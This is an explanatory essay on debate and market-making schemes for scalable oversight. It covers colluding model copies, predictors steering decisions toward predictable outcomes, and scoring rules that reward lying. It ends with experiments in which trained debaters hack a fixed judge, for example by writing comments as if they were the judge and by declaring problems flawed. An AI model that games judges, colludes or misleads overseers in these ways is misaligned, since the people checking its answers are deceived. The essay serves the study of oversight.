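*AI safety via market making* warns of an adversary that releases information "in tiny bits". As the second row shows, the adversary earns nothing extra this way if all the pieces push in the same direction. It gains from reversals, so an adversary with evidence on both sides could present some of the favourable evidence, then the unfavourable evidence, then the rest of the favourable evidence.

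Hubinger found that the scheme resembled an older proposal by Katja Grace, who suggested paying a liar whenever their information changes your mind. Paul Christiano had concluded that this would not work, because the liar could split the information into ever smaller pieces to collect more money. Hubinger responds by requiring an adversary that considers only its next argument. In the example, presenting everything at once moves the prediction by 40 points and the selective opening moves it by only 20, so this adversary presents everything at once and can earn nothing more afterwards.

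A predictor that foresaw all three arguments would also defeat the plan. It would predict 90% from the start, and none of the arguments would change that. But the plan can still work if the predictor expects instalments without knowing what they contain. Suppose the predictor starts at 50% and the adversary can prove the answer. Proving it at once moves the prediction by 50 points. If the adversary first gives a hint that is right 75% of the time, the hint moves the prediction by 25 points. The proof then moves it by another 25 points if the hint was right and 75 if it was wrong, or 37.5 on average. The total averages 62.5 points, even though the predictor correctly accounted for the hint's reliability.

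A commenter on the post argued that even an adversary that looks only one step ahead could gain by withholding evidence at random. The commenter's example has many coins, but one shows the problem. The predictor and the adversary can both see that a coin landed heads. The judge will put heads at 50% unless the adversary shows the coin. If the adversary always shows it, the predictor learns to predict 100% immediately, and the adversary earns nothing. If the adversary shows it half of the time, the judge ends at either 100% or 50%, so the predictor does best by predicting 75%. The adversary then earns 25 points whether or not it shows the coin. After training, the developers deploy a predictor that predicts 75% even when it can see that the coin landed heads.

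Hubinger replied that such an adversary is not short-sighted in the intended sense, because it considers how its own habits shaped the prediction the predictor has already made. Hubinger wants an adversary that treats the prediction as fixed and considers only the effects of its next argument, as causal decision theory prescribes. Hubinger acknowledged that common training methods don't guarantee this reasoning, and proposed checking for it with tools that inspect a model's internal workings.

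Even that kind of reasoning does not remove the problem if the adversary has only one turn. A predictor that says 100% expects the adversary to show the coin. Showing it would not change the prediction, while silence would move it by 50 points, so the short-sighted adversary stays silent. Once the predictor has learned to expect silence and says 50%, the adversary again does better by showing the coin. Their strategies are stable only when the adversary shows it half of the time. A judge who treated silence as suspicious could break this pattern, but the commenter doubted that people would find a suitable rule for every kind of question.

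### Cooperation between copies

Two copies of a model may also predict each other well enough to cooperate without exchanging messages. In market making, they can benefit from this because the predictor's losses and the adversary's gains do not cancel. Suppose the judge will end at 90% and both copies can predict this. If the predictor predicts 90% from the start, the adversary gains nothing. If it starts at 80% and then moves to 90%, its expected loss on the first prediction rises by 0.037, while the adversary gains 0.10. Copies that acted on their combined reward would therefore deliberately start with a wrong prediction.

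Zero-sum scoring removes this surplus. In binary debate and prover-estimator debate, the two rewards always add up to the same total, so the copies cannot increase it by staging a disagreement. But this works only if nobody tampers with the scores and the debaters care about nothing else. Irving and colleagues warn that a capable Alice could hack the debate software so that both sides win every time. Two copies that both wanted to hide a flaw, for reasons unrelated to the score, could also stay silent about it.

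Zero-sum scoring can solve a related problem, in which a predictor makes the world easier to predict. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. A prediction of 90% triggers the care, so it turns out to be far too high. The most accurate prediction is exactly 70%, which leaves these patients without the extra care and causes the most deaths.

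The hospital could instead ask for two predictions, one for each course of action, before choosing. This gives a single predictor another way to cheat. Suppose treatment A works 50% of the time and treatment B 25% of the time. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, an honest predictor leads the hospital to choose A and expects a score of −0.693. If the predictor says that A works only 20% of the time, the hospital chooses B, whose results are easier to predict, and the expected score rises to −0.562. The hospital doesn't discover the lie because it never tries A. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this with one predictor if the hospital always picks the option that looks best.

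Hudson's solution is to use at least two predictors and subtract the average of the others' scores from each one's own:

Sᵢ = s(pᵢ) − average of s(pⱼ) over the other predictors j,

where s is an ordinary proper scoring rule applied to the predictions for the chosen action. In the next table, two predictors are honest about B but may lie about A, and the hospital averages their predictions.

| First predictor on A | Second predictor on A | Treatment chosen | First predictor's expected score |
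|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (true) | 50% (true) | A | 0 |
| 20% (false) | 50% (true) | A | −0.223 |
| 20% (false) | 20% (false) | B | 0 |
| 50% (true) | 20% (false) | A | +0.223 |

A predictor no longer gains by leading the hospital to an easier case, because an easier case helps both predictors equally. A joint lie is also unstable, since either predictor can gain 0.223 by telling the truth. Hudson proves that any rule that provides these incentives and treats all actions, outcomes and predictors alike must be zero-sum.

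This reasoning may fail if the debaters are copies of one model. If each copy assumes that the other will do whatever it does, only the first and third rows are possible. Both give a score of zero, so the copies have no reason to prefer honesty to lying. In *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, a post about the same work, Hudson says that to avoid this, each copy would have to treat only its own prediction as under its control, as causal decision theory recommends. How to ensure this is an open problem.

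Using different models avoids that difficulty, but it can break the theorems' assumption that all the predictors have the same information. Suppose the second predictor knows nothing and says 50% for both treatments. If the first is honest, the hospital chooses A and both predictors score the same. If the first says 20% for A, the average prediction for A falls to 35%, below the 37.5% for B, so the hospital chooses B. The first predictor gains 0.131 by lying.

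Hudson also trained small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Networks trained in the ordinary way learned to steer the decision-maker towards predictable actions. They became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate overall, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy rose and the decision-maker's results kept improving. Zero-sum training also corrected networks that had already learned to manipulate. It worked fastest when the two competing predictions came from the same network with different parts switched off at random, which made them disagree slightly.

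Joint scoring alone would not fix market making. A second predictor could remove the first one's incentive to push the judge towards a predictable opinion, but the adversary would still earn its reward by moving predictions. Joint scoring also assumes that predictors can only predict. In the comments on Hudson's post, a reader pointed out that a predictor able to bribe a candidate to withdraw could bet on the candidate's rival and win, and Hudson agreed. A debater who writes arguments as well as stating probabilities has a milder version of this power, because it can change the judge's mind in a way the other debater has not foreseen.

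### Reading the opponent's thoughts

Knowing what an opponent is thinking can also help the honest side. Irving and colleagues suggested giving each debater the other's activations, the internal numbers a neural network computes while producing its answer. They thought this would make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". If Alice knows where the flaw in her argument is, Bob can find it by reading her activations instead of searching the whole argument. This would help in the case that prover-estimator debate leaves open, where only Alice can find the flaw, but not with obfuscated arguments whose flaw neither debater can find.

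Bob still has to convince a judge who cannot see Alice's activations. He may know she is lying without having a short way to prove it, but he knows which step to attack.

*AI safety via market making* similarly proposes that each argument come with a copy of the adversary saved when it wrote that argument. At the next step, the adversary can question that copy or inspect its internal workings to find lies.

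Shared activations would make some of the other failures easier to cause. If Alice could see Bob's random number before choosing her own, she could force the result of every draw without guessing. She might also see that Bob was less sure of an estimate than his stated probability implied. A developer who shared activations would therefore need an outside source of randomness, and would have to decide when during the debate each side could see the other's activations.

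Neural networks learn by backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each internal number would change the result. Irving and colleagues warn that if this calculation ran from Bob's decisions back into Alice's activations, training would adjust those activations to make Bob act badly. They therefore want Bob's side to treat her activations as fixed inputs. This blocks the most direct way that training could make Alice manipulate Bob, but there may be others. Hudson lists other ways a predictor could come to manipulate outcomes without such a calculation, for example if the model searches for the output with the highest expected score, or if developers repeatedly keep the best-scoring models from a large group. Either process could also favour an Alice whose visible activations mislead Bob.

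### Training a prover and an estimator

Guan and Hou ran the most direct test of whether a prover learns to exploit an estimator, because they trained language models to play prover-estimator debate. The prover defended one answer to each question in QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. At the end of each debate, larger commercial models stood in for the human and voted on whether the last subclaim was true.

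Both roles started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, and trained for up to 100 rounds. The estimator trained every round, using the Brier score of its probabilities. The prover trained every fifth round, using reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. This schedule lets the estimator adapt first, in line with the theory.

Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score varied widely from round to round. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, with a few brief positive spikes, and its behaviour barely differed from the original model's. Results were similar with models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. The largest took four days to complete 120 rounds.

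In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims drifted from the answer it was defending, and the last one had little to do with the one before it. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, although it could read the passage. Guan and Hou write in their abstract that agents exploited the estimator's weaknesses, but their results describe in detail a collapse into uninformative play and show no prover that learned to exploit those weaknesses.

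After that collapse, the estimator was easy to predict because it always output 50%. Under the payments in the theory, a prover that could judge the last subclaim with only 60% accuracy would gain 0.1 per debate against it. The trained prover did not find even this opportunity, which suggests that it was too weak, or its reward too noisy, for the experiment to reveal much about exploitation.

The experiment also differed from the theoretical game. The estimator learned from labels showing whether each subclaim was true, which developers would not have for the questions that debate is meant to settle. Its reward was not the opposite of the prover's, so the training was not strictly zero-sum. The experiment was also based on the 2025 version of the protocol, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues later corrected. Guan and Hou describe two baselines, a single model and an ordinary recursive debate,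 but do not report final-answer accuracy for the baselines or the trained system.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the theory's incentives and how models learn, and say that insufficient scale does not fully explain it. Their evidence is too limited to distinguish between these explanations because, by their own account, the models were small, the debates shallow and the rewards noisy, and they had no measure of obfuscation. They propose training the estimator alone on well-formed subclaims until its probabilities become reliable, and only then training the prover against it.

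## Which scoring rules reward something other than the truth?

A debate can reward something other than the truth even if the judge follows every argument and neither debater can predict the other's moves. The fault then lies in the rule that sets the debaters' rewards, or in the judge's instructions for choosing a winner.

### Gambling when behind

When debaters are rewarded only for winning, the size of a defeat doesn't matter, so a losing debater has reason to gamble, as losing Go players do. Irving and colleagues warn that lying is one way to gamble.

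Suppose the judge ends each debate with a leaning between −1 (entirely for Bob) and 1 (entirely for Alice). Alice is defending a weak answer, and if she argues plainly, the judge will end at −0.2. If she instead raises a confusing side issue, the judge has a 30% chance of ending at 0.1 and a 70% chance of ending at −0.8.

| Alice's choice | Chance of winning | Average reward if a win pays 1 and a loss −1 | Average reward if the leaning is the payment |
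|---|---|---|---|
| Argue plainly | 0% | −1 | −0.2 |
| Raise the side issue | 30% | −0.4 | −0.53 |

If Alice's reward depends only on whether she wins or loses, she gains 0.6 by confusing the judge. If her reward is instead the judge's leaning, and Bob's is the negative of that number, she loses 0.33 by doing so. Irving and colleagues suggest this graded reward, though they are unsure how to get such scores from people. Win-or-lose rewards can have the same average if the verdict is probabilistic. When a judge with leaning a names Alice the winner with probability (1 + a)/2, her average reward is exactly a.

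Grading removes the reward for taking risks, but Alice can still gain by misleading the judge. If the side issue had an even chance of bringing the judge to 0.6 or to −0.8, the average would be −0.1, and she would still do better by raising it. An honest debater can also gain by raising a subtle argument that might not matter, so grading doesn't discourage useful risks.

### The advantage of speaking last

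Turn order made a measurable difference in a 2018 experiment by Irving and colleagues. Two debaters saw a whole image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and one had to claim the true digit and the other a false one. They took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, a small neural network trained to recognise digits from a few random pixels. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not lie about them.

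The judge recognised 48.2% of digits from four random pixels and 59.4% from six. The next table gives the share of debates the honest debater won.

| Pixels | Must the liar name a digit in advance? | Honest debater moves first | Honest debater moves second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | No | 51.0% | 68.4% |
| 4 | Yes | 83.8% | 86.7% |
| 6 | No | 67.4% | 81.5% |
| 6 | Yes | 87.4% | 90.4% |

The honest debater always did better moving second. Making the liar commit to one digit helped the honest debater far more than turn order did, and it cut the advantage of moving second from at least 14 points to about three.

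Another rule of the game let debaters reveal only pixels that were part of the pen stroke, which made certain lies harder to refute. For example, an honest debater arguing that a digit was a 5 and not an 8 could not reveal an empty spot where an 8 would have ink. Most successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9.

In Go, the second player gets 6.5 extra points to offset the disadvantage of moving second. Irving and colleagues suggest a similar correction for debate, which would also require graded scores. Having the debaters speak simultaneously avoids the problem but may make the game harder to learn, and debating twice with the order reversed doubles the judge's reading. All of these remedies make the contest fair to the debaters, but a fair contest can still produce a false answer.

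### When the judge's final belief tracks the truth

Kovařík and Carey study this gap between fairness and truth with "feature debates", their model in which debaters take turns revealing true facts. Each debater first answers with a number between 0 and 1, such as a probability. After both have revealed N facts, the judge makes an estimate. Each debater's score is the opponent's distance from that estimate minus the debater's own distance. If Alice says 0.9, Bob says 0.4 and the judge estimates 0.7, Alice scores 0.1 and Bob scores -0.1.

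This scoring rule is graded and zero-sum, but it rewards closeness to the judge's final estimate rather than to the truth. The estimate is guaranteed to be correct if the answer depends on at most N facts, because either debater can reveal them all. If the answer depends on even one more fact, the estimate can be wrong by as much as the scale allows.

For example, suppose the question is whether an odd number of eleven facts hold, and each debater can reveal ten facts. The judge thinks each fact is equally likely to hold or not. Even if Alice reveals ten of the eleven, the last one still decides the answer, and Bob can use his turns to reveal irrelevant facts. The judge stays at 50%, so both debaters do best by answering 50%, although both know the true answer.

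If the judge instead expects hardly any of the facts to hold, it becomes confident too early. Each time a debater reveals one that does hold, the judge swings from near certainty in one answer to near certainty in the other, and whoever speaks last wins.

Debaters can also win by stalling. Suppose each debater has ten turns and Alice needs seven to make her case. Bob knows four facts, each of which seems to refute her case until she reveals another fact that answers it. Bob can win without saying anything false by raising all four, because Alice then needs eleven turns.

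A developer who doesn't know the right answers can still detect some of these failures by checking whether turn order has a large effect on the judge's final answer. If the judge would end at 40% with one order and 70% with the other, any answer in between is equally good play for both debaters. The truth must be at least 15 points from one end of that range, so good play can produce an error of at least 15 points.

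Finding no order effect doesn't prove that a debate is working, because a short debate still favours the side with a few strong facts over the side with many weaker ones. Kovařík and Carey show that order makes no difference when the facts are independent pieces of evidence, because each debater presents its strongest ones. Suppose the odds of a yes start even. Alice has one fact that multiplies the odds by 8 and five that each double them, while Bob has two that each divide them by 4. If each reveals two facts, the odds are 8 × 2 / (4 × 4) = 1, so the judge ends at 50% in either order. All eight facts together give odds of 16 to 1, or 94%.

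If the evidence is independent and debaters present their strongest facts first, the judge can end the debate once the losing side can no longer catch up. For example, if Alice's latest fact doubled the odds, her next three can multiply them by at most eight.

### Paying both debaters

Zero-sum scoring guards against collusion, but the AI safety researcher Abram Demski argued for a different rule in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. Demski worried that a debater who is already losing a zero-sum debate has nothing to lose by continuing to lie.

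Under Demski's rule, the judge scores each statement as if nobody were going to answer it. A debater who convincingly refutes the previous statement gains 1 point, and the opponent loses 2. A debater who concedes loses no further points. In Demski's example, a user asks how to spend $100. One debater suggests a kitten. The other objects that the user may have to move somewhere that bans pets, and suggests doughnuts for the office. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the user's colleagues avoid doughnuts. The second then concedes, and each debater ends with −1 point.

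The penalty for a refuted lie has to be larger than the gain from telling it, because the debate may end before the opponent can answer. Suppose a convincing lie gains 1 point, the debate ends before a reply with probability p, and the opponent refutes the lie whenever the debate continues. If the penalty is 1 point, the lie earns 1 − (1 − p) = p on average, which is always positive. If the penalty is 2 points, the lie earns 1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1. With a 10% chance of ending at each turn, the average is −0.8, so conceding is better.

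The same penalty can discourage an honest debater from speaking up. Suppose Alice lies and Bob can refute her, but she has a probability q of finding a false reply that convinces the judge. Ignoring the chance that the debate ends first, Bob's expected score from refuting her is 1 − 2q. If q is above one half, he does better by conceding, which leaves the lie unchallenged.

Kovařík had already warned of this kind of problem in a passage that Demski quotes. In the example, a debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but has a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater will mention the flaw if a confused judge declares a draw, but not if both debaters lose when the judge is confused.

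Demski later gave up most of the argument, adding a note to the essay that conceded it gave little reason to prefer non-zero-sum scoring. A commenter had pointed out that if every honest argument has a convincing false reply, the players cannot tell honest play from dishonest play, so no scoring rule based on the judge can make honesty the only stable outcome. If the false replies eventually run out, ordinary zero-sum debate already favours honesty, provided it runs long enough. Demski still hoped that false replies might be harder to find during training, even if they always exist.

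Demski's rule has one advantage that doesn't depend on that argument. Neither debater has to lie, so developers who could detect lies inside a model could penalise every lie they found. In a debate that forces the two sides to give different answers, this would penalise at least one debater even when both played as intended.

### A judge who rules for the likelier side

The most natural instruction for a judge is to rule for whichever side seems more likely to be right. Demski argues that this trains debaters badly, both early and late in training.

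Suppose the judge can add only two numbers at a time. Debaters arguing over the total of a long list should learn to split the list and state a total for each half. But early in training, the judge has no reason to believe either debater's totals, so splitting the list doesn't help a debater win. Catching the opponent in a false total helps a debater only a little, because it doesn't make its own answer right.

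Late in training, the judge has the opposite problem. Suppose Alice always answers first and is right 95% of the time. She makes a false supporting claim with one in ten of her right answers and all of her wrong ones. If Bob exposes a false claim, the chance that her answer is right falls only to 0.095/(0.095 + 0.05), or 66%. A judge who rules for whichever side is more likely to be right still rules for Alice. Bob gets no reward for exposing the false claim, and Alice has little reason to stop making them.

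Other simple instructions to the judge also have faults. If the judge accepts every claim that nobody answers, the last speaker can say anything and have it accepted. If the judge rules against the first debater it catches in a falsehood, debaters do best by saying as little as possible. A debater who says only "The sum is 92" gives the opponent nothing to attack, while one who shows how the halves add up risks being caught in an error and gains nothing for it.

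One reply to Demski's argument proposed that the judge treat an unchallenged claim as one that its author could have defended in the remaining turns. Bob then has to challenge the half he thinks is wrong, and Alice has to be able to defend it. This works once the debaters are competent, but the assumption is false for untrained ones, so the proposal doesn't solve the early problem. To address the late problem, developers could hide from the judge which debater answered first, or assign the sides at random.

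### A critic who copies the answer

In 2026, researchers used the 2018 image game again to compare three ways of rewarding the critic. They divided each image into 36 cells. A proposer named what the image showed, and then the proposer and the critic revealed two cells each. In consultancy, the proposer chose all four cells. The debaters were not trained and instead searched for the moves that the judge would score best.

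After seeing the cells, the judge gives the proposer's answer a score J(a) and the critic's answer a score J(b). The proposer tries to maximize the payoff, and the critic tries to minimize it.

| Rule | When the critic answers | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | Never | J(a) |
| Early answer | After the proposer's answer, before any cells | J(a) − J(b) |
| Late answer | After all the cells | J(a) − J(b) |

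A critic can cast doubt on anything without penalty, even when it has no better answer, and this can leave the judge with too little confidence in a correct answer. The early-answer rule is meant to fix this by making the critic defend an alternative.

The repair fails if the critic may give the same answer as the proposer. Suppose the image shows a 7, the proposer answers 7, and good play on both sides would leave the judge's score at 0.60 for 7 and 0.25 for 1. If the critic answers 1, the proposer's payoff is 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35. If the critic also answers 7, the proposer's payoff is 0.60 − 0.60 = 0, which is better for the critic. The payoff is then zero whichever cells the debaters reveal, so neither has any reason to choose informative ones.

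Under the late-answer rule, the critic can't fix the payment at zero in advance. If 7 is ahead after all the cells, the critic answers 7 and the payment is zero. If 1 is ahead by 0.45 to 0.40, the critic answers 1 and the payment is −0.05. The proposer therefore needs cells that keep 7 ahead, and the critic looks for cells that favour another answer. Once 7 is safely ahead, the proposer gains nothing by making the judge more certain.

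To test the rules, the researchers trained judges on the debates, using the true labels. These are the results for handwritten digits when the judge saw only the cells, not the debaters' answers.

| Rule | Judge correct | Proposer's answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 95.8% | — |
| No answer | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| Early answer | 58.4% | 93.8% |
| Late answer | 87.8% | 88.1% |

Under the early-answer rule, the judge scored slightly below the 60.6% that an ordinary judge achieved with random cells. The proposer's answers were still as good as under the other rules. The rule therefore worked well for training the proposer but was nearly worthless for checking an answer. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) argues more generally that judge accuracy is the wrong measure for comparing oversight methods.

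The collapse did not occur when the judge could also see the answers. All three rules scored between 93.3% and 94.1% on digits, compared with 94.4% for consultancy. The judge had learned to accept the proposer's answer almost every time. This bears on Demski's worry about judges that are too trusting, because the proposer still had enough incentive to answer correctly. But these judges needed true labels to learn when to reject an answer.

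### Optimising against an untrained judge

The researchers also tested judges trained only on random cells, as in 2018. They used the no-answer rule and varied how hard the debaters optimised by having each debater pick at random from its best k moves, a method called quantilization. With k = 1 a debater always makes its best move, and with the largest k it reveals cells at random. The proposer still gives whichever answer it expects to score best, so when cells are revealed at random, it gives the answer the judge would favour on average over every possible set of four cells.

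The table shows how often the proposer's answer was right. In the "altered" versions, the researchers removed the simplest statistical differences between the classes.

| Images | Random cells | Consultancy, full strength | Debate, full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Digits, altered | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.0% |
| Clothes | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.5% |
| Clothes, altered | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.3% |
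| Photographs | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| Photographs, altered | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

As the proposer optimised harder, consultancy got worse by 3 to 23 points on every set, while debate stayed much closer to its starting level. The comparison with random cells is weaker evidence for debate. Even at the best setting for two equally strong debaters, debate beat random cells by at most 2.9 points, and by less than one point on four of the six sets.

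The likely explanation is that a few unusual sets of cells make the judge confident in a wrong answer. A consultant searches for these sets, and a critic spoils them by adding two cells of its own. Choosing cells at random mostly avoids them too. The critic protected an exploitable judge but added little information, even though the best four cells for each image would have brought the judge within about two points of a classifier that saw the whole image.

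A stronger critic generally made the proposer's answers slightly more accurate, but it made the judge's verdicts less accurate because more of the evidence came from the critic, which was trying to lower the judge's confidence.

These results come from a task where random evidence is unusually helpful. Four random patches reveal a good deal about a digit, but a question about a novel's plot could rarely be settled with four random lines. The debaters also couldn't argue in words. When the researchers let them attach a one-bit symbol to each cell, the debaters used it mostly to repeat the proposer's answer, and accuracy barely changed.

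The question put to the judge mattered more than any of this. In one version, the researchers trained the judge only to predict whether the proposer's answer was right. With ten of the thirteen judges, the proposer's accuracy fell to about 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes, while the judge's training score kept improving. A judge can score well by predicting that answers are wrong when nearly all of them are. The researchers recommend training the judge to give a probability for every possible answer. For untrained judges, they suggest asking how likely each debater's answer is to be correct rather than who won.

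### Rewarding the side with more to say

A judge can also set a rule unrelated to the subject and learn from how the debaters respond. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) imagine a politician who wants to know whether past rises in the minimum wage coincided with higher or lower productivity. Two economists argue opposite sides, and each must supply four historical examples, which the politician can verify. One side has 32 examples to choose from and the other has 8, so both can easily find four.

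The politician could announce a preference for countries with seven-letter names. The length of a country's name is irrelevant to economics, but the economist with more examples is more likely to have four that match the preference.

Heckett and Conitzer turn this idea into a precise rule. The politician marks each possible set of four examples at random, with a probability of about 0.45%, and publishes the list of marked sets. Four examples can be chosen from 32 in 35,960 ways, but from 8 in only 70 ways, so the economist with 32 examples can offer about 162 marked sets on average, while the economist with 8 can offer only 0.3. A marked set beats an unmarked one, and coin tosses made in advance decide which of any two marked sets wins. If both economists know all the examples, some list of this kind picks the side with more evidence at least 99.99% of the time.

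If neither economist knows what the other could offer, the politician can instead rank all possible sets at random and choose whoever submits the higher-ranked one. The economist with fewer examples then wins with probability 70/(35,960 + 70), or about 0.2%.

Both rules reward having more arguments to choose from, which is a good guide to the truth only if the right side has more of them. Eight large, careful studies may be worth more than 32 poor ones, but these rules would almost certainly choose the 32. They also rely on the politician checking every example. If a language model could write almost endless plausible arguments for either answer, the number available to each side would no longer indicate which answer is right.

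Heckett and Conitzer also prove that in some debates the best rule chooses certain verdicts at random, so a judge who always names a definite winner makes more mistakes. Determining whether a rule that never errs exists is NP-complete, so no known method can do it quickly for every large problem, though calculating how often a given rule errs is much easier.

### Opposed debaters who have to learn what wins

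All the rules so far assume that the debaters know how the judge will respond. In the theory of Lechner and colleagues, the debaters have to learn this from the judge's verdicts. A standard way of stating the critic's goal then gives the critic no guidance.

The proposer loses a round when the judge rejects its answer, and the critic loses when the judge accepts it. If each debater's goal is to minimise its losses in the worst case, every strategy for the critic counts as equally good, including always agreeing with the proposer. This is because the critic's worst case is a proposer that is always right and always gives an argument nobody can refute, so the critic loses every round whatever it does.

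In one example, the debaters face the same yes-or-no question repeatedly. The proposer can use an argument that leads the judge to the right answer whatever the critic says, or one that leads the judge to adopt the critic's answer. It starts with a random answer and a random argument, and changes them only after a loss. If the critic always agrees, a proposer that starts with the wrong answer and the second argument never loses, so it keeps both forever. This happens one time in four, so 1,000 rounds produce at least 250 wrong answers on average.

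The proposed fix scores the critic by regret, which here means ignoring rounds that no critic could have won. A critic that always disagrees then has no regret, and it forces the proposer to drop every losing combination. The average falls to at most 1.5 wrong answers, however many rounds they play. The original scoring fails because the critic plans only for the worst case. A critic trained against an ordinary, fallible proposer would win some rounds by disagreeing, and might learn to disagree without any change to its reward.

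Lechner and colleagues give another example to support their case for cooperation. They report that opposed debaters can be wrong in half of its rounds, even with regret as the goal, while cooperating debaters are wrong at most once. The example's stated rules seem to support a weaker claim, that a proposer can be right every time and still lose half of its debates. The answer to every question but one is no, and the debaters know this. An opposed proposer who says no may pick the wrong supporting argument and lose half of its debates, but it would lose all of them by saying yes, so it has no reason to give the wrong answer.

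In this theory, cooperating debaters already share the aim of giving as few wrong answers as possible. Developers can't simply reward debaters for achieving this aim, because neither the developers nor the debaters see the right answers. If developers rewarded both debaters whenever the judge accepted an answer, the pair would do best by finding whatever answer the judge accepts. Jiang and colleagues did not face this problem in their work on disagreement resolution, because they asked existing models to cooperate and did not train them on a shared reward.

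## How do trained debaters exploit the judge?

A developer who trains debaters against a fixed judge rewards any argument that wins the verdict, even when the judge is wrong. Early in training, a debater wins mostly by being right, because right answers are easier to find than the judge's weak spots. As training continues, more of its wins come from exploiting those weak spots. This is called judge hacking, and it can happen even if no debater intends to deceive.

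Suppose a debater writes several drafts and submits the one the judge rates highest. Each draft has a 50% chance of being right, a 49% chance of being wrong in an ordinary way, and a 1% chance of being wrong but containing a trick that makes the judge rate it above any right answer.

| Drafts written | Right answer submitted | Trick submitted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% |
| 4 | 90% | 4% |
| 16 | 85% | 15% |
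| 64 | 53% | 47% |
| 256 | 8% | 92% |

The judge's average rating rises with every extra draft, but accuracy peaks early and then collapses. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, because it repeatedly makes highly rated answers more likely.

If we add a critic that exposes nine tricks in ten, accuracy with 256 drafts rises from 8% to 77%, but with 2,560 drafts it falls back to 8%. The critic may also learn to trick the judge. Debate could therefore prevent judge hacking, postpone it, or move it from the proposer to the critic.

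### Tricks that human debaters found

People found ways to exploit judges before anyone trained language models to debate. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes research at OpenAI in the second half of 2019 on how evaluators could get correct answers from experts in subjects the evaluators did not know. People played the debaters, and those defending a wrong answer could dodge direct questions, steer the discussion away from their weakest point, or use a word in two senses.

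A structured format counters dodging and steering. The opponent chooses which of a debater's explicit claims to dispute, as in the prime-counting debate, and the debate continues on that claim alone, so changing the subject no longer helps.

Debaters can still exploit ambiguous words in this format. Suppose Alice argues that a fan lowers the temperature of an empty room. She claims that a fan makes air cooler, and that cooler air has a lower temperature. The first claim is true only if "cooler" means "cooler on the skin", and the second only if it means "colder on a thermometer". Alice can wait to see which claim Bob disputes and then choose the meaning that makes it true.

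Cross-examination was introduced to counter this. Bob may question a copy of Alice that has seen the debate only up to the point where she used the ambiguous word. The copy doesn't know which claim he will dispute, so it can't choose whichever meaning helps Alice. Bob can then show its answer to the judge. This is easy with a language model because developers can restart it from any earlier point. Cross-examination catches debaters who change their story, but it doesn't help with obfuscated arguments, where even the debater making the argument may not know where the flaw is.

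### Selecting for persuasion

The first results with language models were encouraging. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues let the debaters read a science-fiction story that the judge could not see. The researchers made the debaters more persuasive by generating 16 candidate speeches and keeping the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-16 sampling. Judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, and human judges did better than AI judges in every format.

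In 2024, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters through self-play on questions about a story. They assigned each debater the wrong answer half of the time. Judges answered more accurately when the debaters had been trained.

Neither result shows what happens under heavy training. Choosing the best of 16 speeches is mild optimization, and in the simple model above, choosing from 16 drafts still gives much better answers than using a single draft.

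The judges in these experiments had known biases. Khan and colleagues swapped the order of the speeches because AI judges can favour a speech for its position. Newer judges still have this bias. MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges tested in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the experimenters reversed the order of the two answers. Swapping the order removes any advantage from position, but a preference for longer answers is harder to correct because a debater controls how much it writes.

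### Training with no critic

A 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues shows judge hacking during training most clearly. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The model at first solved slightly fewer problems than the judge, which solved about 66%, but soon overtook it. The experimenters used the correct answers only to measure progress, except in one comparison run that rewarded the model directly for answering correctly.

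In the baseline, a proposer called Alice submitted a solution and the judge accepted or rejected it. Her reward rose throughout training, but her accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined.

To track the judge, the experimenters used the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, which measures how closely its verdicts match the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

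TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects, and FN is the number of right answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

Suppose that 70 of 100 answers are right. The judge accepts 63 of those and 9 of the wrong ones, for an MCC of 0.61. After more training, 70 answers are still right, but the judge now accepts 69 of those and 24 of the wrong ones. The proposer's reward rises from 72% to 93% although its answers haven't improved, and the MCC falls to 0.33. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a decline of this kind, and the MCC fell steadily in the baseline.

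Alice's most striking trick was to write comments as if she were the judge or an opponent, though this version had no opponent. She did this in about 90% of her answers by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. She also used authoritative language, skipped steps and declared problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

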